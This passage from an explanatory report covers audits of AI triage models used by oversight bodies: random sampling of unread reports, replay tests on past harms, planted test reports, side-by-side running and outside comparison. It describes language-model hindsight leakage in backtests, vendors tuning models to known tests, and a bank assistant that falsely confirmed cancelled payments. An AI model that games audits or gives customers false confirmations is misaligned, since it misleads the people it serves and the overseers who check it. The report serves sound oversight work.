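| 10% random, estimate from those only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, most tax found | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
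| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The mixed methods found only 5% to 7% less tax than pure targeting, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Pure targeting gave a steady estimate, but it was off by 16% on average because its model learned mostly from suspicious returns. The weighted methods were right on average, but in any one year their estimate could easily be off by a quarter or more. An oversight body that mixes targeted and random review should therefore pool results from several periods before it draws conclusions about recall.

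These results may overstate how well targeting works. The pool was itself a random sample of taxpayers, weighted towards certain groups, and Henderson and colleagues warn that methods without deliberate exploration may do worse with a larger population. Serious reports are also rarer than tax errors. Nearly half of the randomly chosen audits found at least $200 of underpaid tax, whereas only one in a hundred or a thousand low-ranked reports might matter.

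The IRS has since cut its random sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, and to about 4,000 by 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An AI model now scores returns before the IRS draws the sample. To choose 1,500 of the returns, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error and picks at random within each group, so every return has a chance of selection. It chooses the other 2,500 because they are likely to produce a large change.

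The new sample has included fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, down from more than 2,500. With a fifth of the data, a repeat of Elzayn and colleagues' analysis would have uncertainty ranges more than twice as wide. GAO also found that the IRS had no documentation complete enough for its analysts to rerun the models. This is a serious flaw because a weighted estimate depends on an accurate record of each return's chance of selection. The agency may struggle to fix it, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that staff cuts have left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools.

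### Fresh labels for training

The sampled reports also help correct selective labels by supplying some of the missing ones. In the invented hospital, screeners escalated only 10 of 1,000 reports about late doses, and 45 severe ones went unnoticed among the other 990. If staff read 110 of those 990 at random, they would expect to find five severe reports, each given a weight of nine to represent the unread ones. Those five would count as 45, and adding the five severe reports that screeners escalated gives 50 in 1,000, the true rate. A model trained with these weights would correctly rank late doses above bland reports.

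Sampling by category matters here because if the hospital drew 110 reports from all 10,762 that the screeners set aside, only about ten would be about late doses, and probably none of those would be severe.

The IRS trains one of its main selection models, the Discriminant Function system, on random audits and leaves out the targeted ones. This keeps the model's past selections from biasing it, but it also discards most of the agency's audit data. Henderson and colleagues found that adding targeted results improved predictions in their simulation. A triage model could likewise learn from both randomly sampled reports and those it ranked high, provided that developers weight them correctly.

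An oversight body should not train and test a model on the same sample. Once developers have adjusted the model to catch the 15 important reports that staff found last year, its success on those 15 is weak evidence of its recall. Developers can train on last year's sample and test on this year's. As long as sampling continues, the body will keep getting new labels for the kinds of report that the model ranks low.

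### Where sampling falls short

Sampling takes time from reports that are more likely to matter. At ten minutes each, 100 extra reports a month take about 17 hours. If the body cannot add those hours, staff must skip the bottom half of the 200 reports they usually read. If that half contains 12 of the 40 important reports, they would miss 12 a month to find one or two in the sample. A sample of 20 a month takes little time, but after a year staff would have found about three important reports, and recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. Small bodies may do better with one large audit every few years than a tiny one every month.

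Fully examining sampled reports can also burden other people. Critics of random tax audits object that the audits trouble honest taxpayers, and more than half of the random audits in Henderson and colleagues' data found almost nothing. Reviewers could limit this burden by reading the whole sample but questioning hospitals or firms only where a report leaves real doubt.

A harder problem is that reviewers overlook things. The IRS estimates how much tax its examiners would have found if all of them were as good as the best, which raises its figure for underreporting by individuals from the $145 billion a year detected to $278 billion. By that estimate, even near line-by-line audits miss almost half. GAO notes that the method could overstate or understate the true amount.

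If reviewers in the earlier example recognised only 52% of important reports, the share implied by the IRS figures, the model would have missed about 230 important reports instead of 120. Reviewers would also have overlooked the same share above the cut-off, so the model's recall would still be 80%, but the body would be acting on only about 42% of all important reports. The audit measures the ranking fairly when reviewers overlook the same share of important reports above and below the cut-off, but it doesn't measure how many they overlook.

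Reviewers may not recognise any cases of a new kind of harm. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual examiners reviewed the same returns, all from taxpayers with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally picked out different problems. An oversight body could likewise give part of its sample to readers from another field, such as a nurse or a software engineer, and ask them to note anything strange, even if it fits no category.

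A sample has a fair chance of catching a new harm if the harm is common. The bank assistant that falsely confirmed cancelled payments accounted for 60 of every 10,000 complaints. A regulator that sampled 100 of its 10,000 complaints a month would see about seven of these in a year. One person who read all seven might notice the pattern, but seven people who each read one probably would not.

Random sampling can easily miss rare harms. If all ten of the year's liver-failure reports are among the 95,000 that a medicines agency leaves unread, a random sample of 1,200 has a 12% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 24,600 reports. At ten minutes each, that would take about 4,100 hours, or more than two years' work for one person. An agency with that much staff time could instead lower its cut-off for which reports it reads.

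## Audits that use known harms and outside comparison

A random sample of reports may miss a rare harm, but an auditor who already knows about one can find the reports that described it and see how the model ranked them. Auditors can also test the model on an invented harm, compare it with a second system, or check it against records that other people keep.

### Replay tests

Suppose a medicines agency confirmed in September 2025 that a sleeping pill can cause liver failure, and that nine reports of this had arrived since January 2024. In a replay test, the agency takes each month's reports as they stood at the time, without later follow-up information, runs the model on them and applies that month's cut-off. The model scores the first three reports below the cut-off and the fourth, from May 2024, above it. Staff could therefore have read about the harm 16 months before the agency confirmed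 it, though they might not have recognised it from one report.

A model that put every report of liver failure first would also pass, so the agency's test needs to include some suspected harms that proved false. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) describe what they call the first test set of this kind in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. They started with 975 safety changes to US drug labels in 2013 and dropped those that were not really new or would be hard to look up in data, which left 62 true pairs of a drug and a reaction. They made 75 false pairs by matching the same drugs and reactions at random and checking that the labels did not link them.

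They then applied the FDA's main statistical method for detecting signals to the drug reports available at successive dates.

| Reports received up to | AUC | Typical (median) number of reports per true pair |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 0.81 | 17 |
| End of 2012 | 0.82 | 17 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 | 19 |
| End of 2010 | 0.75 | 17 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 | 14 |
| End of 2008 | 0.70 | 13 |
| End of 2007 | 0.70 | 11 |

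The method looks good on the 2013 data, but some of those reports may have arrived after the FDA had publicised the harm. It was much weaker about five years earlier, when a warning would have been most useful. Testing on old, famous harms can also lead developers to choose the wrong settings. An earlier study of well-known reactions counted a pair as suspicious once three medical articles mentioned it, but Harpaz and colleagues got much better results on the newer harms with a threshold of one article.

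The date of confirmation can also be a misleading benchmark. Harpaz and colleagues warn that the FDA may start investigating up to two years before it changes a label. If the agency in the example had opened its inquiry in September 2023, the model's alert in May 2024 would have come eight months after the inquiry began.

Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) built a much larger European set, described in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*. They used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to list the side effects in successive versions of the official product information for 1,479 medicines. Of the 110,823 drug-reaction pairs, 28,289 first appeared after the medicine's approval, or about 940 a year over 30 years. They checked the latest version of each document by hand and found the extraction 95.1% accurate, with omissions the most common error. An omission in an older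 version could make a reaction look newer than it was. The set also leaves out medicines that only national agencies have approved, and it contains no false pairs, so a tester would have to add them.

*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* notes that few reference sets record when a harm emerged, and that good results on established reactions may not carry over to new ones because people report the two differently. Researchers have replayed statistical methods in other ways, such as recalculating the scores every three months after a drug's launch, as in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. All these tests rank pairs of drugs and reactions, so an oversight body would have to adapt the method to replay a model that ranks individual reports.

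Uppsala Monitoring Centre tested vigiRank on historical signals and later used it live. According to Caster and colleagues, its improvement over disproportionality analysis was larger in live use than in the earlier test, possibly because staff applied the two methods differently. The historical test did not exaggerate vigiRank's benefit, but the same may not hold for a language model, which, unlike vigiRank's simple formula, can contain knowledge about the drugs.

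### When the model already knows the answer

A language model trained in 2026 would probably give a high rank to a February 2021 vaccine report describing a clot with low platelets, but only because it has read about the later diagnosis. This problem is called hindsight leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training text includes both news of an event and later articles about its outcome, so a model learns the two together.

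Even a faint memory can distort the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study models that forecast events, and assume that leaked knowledge pulls a forecast part of the way towards the truth. Let *h* be the probability the model would give honestly, *y* the outcome (1 if the harm is real) and *w* the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1. The model then answers

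p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Let p be the probability a model gives a harm, and let y be 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. If memory of the outcome moves p a share w of the way toward y, it reduces the error, (p − y)², by a share of w(2 − w). For example, suppose a model without leakage would give a real harm a probability of 20%, for an error of 0.64. With half the answer leaked, it gives 60% and the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. Under this assumption, leakage reduces error most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered well, which are the harms an auditor would be most tempted to replay.

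The usual check for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers in training, is to compare its results on events before and after its training cut-off (the date when its training data end, not the triage cut-off). Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models on questions whose answers emerged after the models' training cut-offs, so none could have memorised them, yet the check still suggested leakage in four. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended, so their forecasts get worse for later events even without leakage. Equal results before and after the cut-off do not rule out leakage either.

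They propose two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cut-off, since without leakage (the model having learned the outcomes in training) its knowledge should fade gradually. The other compares the model with an older one whose training ended before any of the harms in the test became known. Suppose the new model's average error is 0.10 on harms confirmed before its training cut-off and 0.16 on later ones, while the older model's is 0.15 and 0.17. The new model's error rose by 0.06 and the older one's by 0.02, so the estimated effect of leakage is the difference, 0.04. Without leakage, the new model's error on the earlier harms would be about 0.14. This assumes that, leakage aside, both models' performance changes over time by the same amount. If the older model is too weak to show that change, the estimate of leakage will be too high.

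Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in models to test the methods, which detected the leaks. Among leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage and no significant leakage at the tested dates in five others that had looked suspicious. Replay tests can therefore be worth running on language models, but an auditor has to show that a particular test is free of leakage.

Simpler precautions are less reliable. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2021 may not work, because *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found that models struggled with simpler date tasks, although those that reasoned at length did much better. Removing names may not help either, since the same paper cites evidence that models can see through anonymisation in long documents.

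The stated training cut-off can be wrong too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023. When told that its cut-off was November 2023, the model gave the date and place of a US-China summit held that month, though it might have guessed from earlier news. The paper recommends using the model's release date as a firmer limit. A triage system that searches the web needs a further check, because date-restricted results can still reflect later events. For example, a search for "wuhan" restricted to the period before December 2018 still gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous later.

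The choice of cases can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a test written in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because nobody could yet know that it was yes. Similarly, a replay file that contains only confirmed harms rewards a model for treating every report as serious. The file should include ordinary reports and false alarms in about the proportions that staff receive.

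The safest replay uses harms that the body confirmed after the model's release, or that it confirmed privately and never published. Both kinds are scarce, so the estimate of recall would be as rough as one based on ten liver reports. Drug agencies may have more cases to use, since Europe adds hundreds of reactions to product information each year, but doctors often write about a reaction well before the label changes. A replay test also cannot show whether the model would miss harms that nobody ever confirmed.

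### Planted reports

Airports have long tested screeners with planted threats. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener notices. The screener learns the result at once. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 such tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The scores also predicted how well 474 of the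 screeners did when people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Planted tests can therefore measure how well screeners detect real threats, which had been uncertain because an earlier study found a modest link in one dataset and none in another.

An oversight body could use the method on its reviewers, but measuring each one would take a long time. If a reviewer reads 200 reports a month and 2.9% of them are planted, it takes about 17 months to reach 100 planted reports. Buser and colleagues cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8 when a result affects someone's job. By their formula, that would take about 170 planted reports. A small body could measure its team as a whole, but should not judge individuals this way.

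Testing the model is much easier, because it can score thousands of planted reports in an afternoon. The auditor writes a report with a known correct priority, then makes copies that differ in one respect but describe the same facts. The model should give every copy the same priority. For example, one copy of a pump failure report comes from a cardiologist and another from the patient's daughter. Others change "the patient died" to "the patient expired", swap the manufacturer's name, or use the polished wording of a lawyer.

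Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs of reports that differ only in whether the sender is a doctor or a patient. In 85 pairs, both versions fall on the same side of the cut-off. In 12, only the doctor's version passes the cut-off, and in 3, only the patient's does. If the sender made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the model probably favours doctors. The auditor should count only pairs in which the sender's expertise gives no good reason to treat the two versions differently.

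Scoring copies on a test system checks only the ranking. To check the whole process, the auditor has to send reports through the public form, where a chatbot might answer a report as if it were a question, the duplicate finder might merge it with another, or a tired reviewer might close it. *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness* describes a study in Jordan that similarly used covert simulated patients to see how pharmacies handled suspected serious drug reactions.

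A false report about a real company, planted in a live system, could enter the official counts, prompt an inspection or become public within hours, now that the FDA publishes reports in real time. The auditor needs a sealed list of planted reports and someone with the authority to remove them before they spread. Using an invented company would protect real ones, but both the model and the reviewers might detect that it doesn't exist.

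Even airports have difficulty making test images realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images to 83 screeners. Earlier ratings had found that about one in six projected images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats slightly easier to spot. Without this effect, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Artificial-looking images were much rarer in packed bags (7%) than among loose items in a tray (45%).

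To create planted reports, an oversight body should start from real old ones, keep their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and change as little as possible. A language model asked to invent 100 complaints from scratch would probably write them too neatly. Planted reports are also limited by their author's imagination. An auditor can invent a new kind of harm and test whether the system detects it, but the next real one may look quite different.

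### Running two systems side by side

When a body replaces a triage system, it can keep the old one running for a while and give both the same reports. Suppose each selects 200 of a month's 1,000 reports, and 150 reports are selected by both. Staff read those 150, the 50 that only the old system chose and the 50 that only the new one chose, without knowing which system chose each report.

| Selected by | Reports read | Deserve attention |
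|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 150 | 30 |
| Old system only | 50 | 4 |
| New system only | 50 | 9 |

The new system found 39 important reports and the old one found 34. The comparison took 50 extra readings, or about eight hours at ten minutes each. One month is not enough to choose between the systems, because two equally good systems would differ at least this much about a quarter of the time. If the pattern held for six months, with 54 important reports found only by the new system and 24 found only by the old one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

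Reading the disagreements as well as counting them can reveal a blind spot that the totals don't show, as with the ombudsman's funeral-plan complaints.

Using the overlap to estimate how many important reports both systems missed makes the pair look better than it is, because two models trained on the same past decisions tend to miss the same reports. If the two made their choices independently, the total number of important reports would be about 34 × 39 / 30, or 44, and staff have found 43 of them. In this example the true total is 50. Only a random sample of the reports that neither system selected would reveal the other seven.

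Few bodies have published such a comparison. The vigiRank study compared methods that staff had used in different years. Staff sent 14% of drug-reaction pairs for in-depth assessment under the old method but only 9% with vigiRank. Caster and colleagues suggest that the better list may have unconsciously raised the staff's standards. If staff had assessed pairs from both methods at the same time, in one shuffled list, they would have applied the same standard to both.

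### Inspections, court cases and news

Outside records can reveal failures that all the body's own systems share. A clear example comes from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* recounts that the CQC introduced a tool called Intelligent Monitoring after a public inquiry into needless deaths at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The tool gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs public hospitals, a risk score based on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblowers' reports. Each trust scored 0, 1 or 2 on each indicator, and its risk score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total.

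*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the ratings that large expert teams gave trusts in 103 later inspections.

| Score before the inspection | Inspectors rated it good or outstanding | Inspectors rated it as needing improvement or inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 | 53 |
| Total | 21 | 82 | 103 |

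The tool put 39 of the 82 poorly performing trusts in the high-risk group, a recall of 48%. Picking 50 trusts at random would have done equally well. Its AUC for telling poor from good trusts was 0.54, barely above chance. It did somewhat better with the 13 trusts rated inadequate, the lowest grade. It put 6 of them in the highest risk band of 27 trusts, where chance would have put three or four, but missed the other 7.

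This comparison was possible because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score. If it had inspected only the 50 high-risk trusts, it would have found problems at 39 of them, a precision of 78%, and might well have concluded that the tool worked. But it also inspected the low-risk trusts and found problems at 81% of them.

This evidence is limited because the tool was a simple sum, not a trained model, and scored organisations instead of individual reports. Inspectors may also have brought some visits forward because of other information, and Griffiths and colleagues accepted that inspectors' ratings could be unreliable or measure something different from the indicators. They suggested trying machine learning and, if that failed, inspecting every trust in turn or choosing trusts at random. Reports from the public may be a better source than the indicators. *Wisdom of patients*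 (2017) found that a score built from pooled patient feedback could identify a high-risk group of organisations to inspect.

An oversight body can run a similar check without inspections. It lists harms revealed in the past year by court judgments, product recalls, newspaper investigations or another agency's data, then searches its own files for earlier reports of each. If it finds none, people did not report the harm or a firm left it out of its reports, and better ranking would not have helped. If reports arrived but ranked low, triage failed. If someone read them and closed them, the problem lies with the reviewers. The FTC, for instance, could look up how it sorted the seven complaints about ChatGPT and delusions that *WIRED* found.

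Some evidence suggests that complaints contain early warnings. A 2018 review by the consumer group US PIRG, quoted in a newsletter from the business-data company Cobalt Intelligence, found that complaints had indicated problems at Wells Fargo, TCF National Bank and Sallie Mae before regulators cited them. This evidence is limited because a fair test would also count the companies that had similar complaints and turned out to have done nothing wrong. Outside sources have limits too, since journalists and lawyers tend to pursue dramatic or expensive harms, and a court case can take years.

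### The end of published complaint narratives

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if they can see what the body received. For US consumer finance, they have been able to use the CFPB's public database, which since 2015 has included complaint narratives from people who agreed to publication. Of about 17.2 million complaints, 3,840,115 (22%) had a published narrative in August 2026, according to Cobalt Intelligence.

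On 14 August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the narratives and the charts based on them. It argued that the narratives are unverified, give only one side, come from an unrepresentative group of customers and do not always describe a breach of the law. It believes they mislead consumers, who expect official information to be reliable, and needlessly harm companies' reputations. The Bureau will still collect complaints and share them with other regulators, and it is moving the old narratives to its online reading room for freedom-of-information disclosures.

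Industry groups welcomed the decision. *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), from AFSA, which represents lenders, argues that "a complaint is a claim, not a finding" and that a single unchecked story can follow a company for years. The law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) adds that people sometimes complained about the wrong company.

In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, consumer groups object to the removal. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America points out that the narratives were published only with consumers' consent and helped the press, Congress and law enforcement spot local problems. Mike Litt of PIRG argues that public complaints give companies a reason to fix problems. James Wylie of the National Fair Housing Alliance expects discrimination to become harder to prove.

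The Bureau's strongest argument, about consumers who treat a complaint as a verdict, has little bearing on auditing. An auditor needs to know what the Bureau received and what it did next, whether or not the complaint was true. Fifteen fields per complaint remain public, including the company, the product, the type of problem and the company's response. Outsiders can still use these to count complaints and notice a sudden rise, but not to check whether a complaint sits under the right heading, whether a bank refused a valid claim, or whether a model ranks blunt complaints below polished ones. Most of the studies of complaint wording described earlier depended on the narratives.

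The old narratives remain useful, but language models have probably trained on many of them, which makes them doubtful for a replay test. New, unpublished narratives would make a much cleaner test, but only the Bureau and the agencies it shares them with can use them. The Bureau could give vetted researchers secure access, which would allow independent tests while protecting companies' reputations.

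### Who could run the audits, and what to publish

The oversight body is best placed to run replay tests and side-by-side comparisons because it has the old reports, the cut-offs and the staff. But it also has a reason to choose harms that its system handles well. An outsider could reduce that risk by choosing the harms and sealing the list before the test.

Planted reports need to come from people further removed from the triage staff, because staff who know what is coming will look for it. In the United States, an agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own legal powers, could plant the reports and remove them afterwards. In other countries, a national audit office could do this. Governments, police and airport operators run similar covert tests at airports. An outside auditor would need access to the model, so the oversight body must secure that access in its contract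 with the vendor.

Universities and journalists are well suited to outside comparison. In the CQC case, researchers from King's College London could compare the regulator's risk scores with its inspection ratings because it published both. The study used the same division into high and low risk that the CQC and the UK's National Audit Office had already used, so the tool failed by the regulator's own measure.

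An oversight body should publish how many harms it tested, how many the model caught and how early, how many reports staff would have had to read, and what changed afterwards. It should keep the planted texts and the list of replayed harms private while they are in use, because a vendor could tune its model to them and a firm could learn from them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images every year. An oversight body could retire some of its tests each year and publish them, so that outsiders can judge whether they were hard enough.

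### Which audit catches which failure

Nobody seems to have run all these designs on one triage system, so the marks in the table are judgements. "Reporter bias" means ranking a report by who sent it or how well they write. Replay tests are poor at detecting gaming because firms wrote the old reports before they had a model to adapt to. Running two systems side by side can't expose a feedback loop if both learned from the same decisions. Random sampling can detect a vendor's change, but it may take a year to collect enough reports.

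| Failure | Random sampling | Replay tests | Planted reports | Side-by-side running | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| New kind of harm | Partly | Partly, if the model has not learned of it | Only kinds the auditor imagines | Partly | Yes, but late |
| Feedback loop | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Reporter bias | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
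| Gaming | Partly | No | Yes for wording, no for missing reports | No | Yes, if others recorded the event |
| Vendor change | Slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
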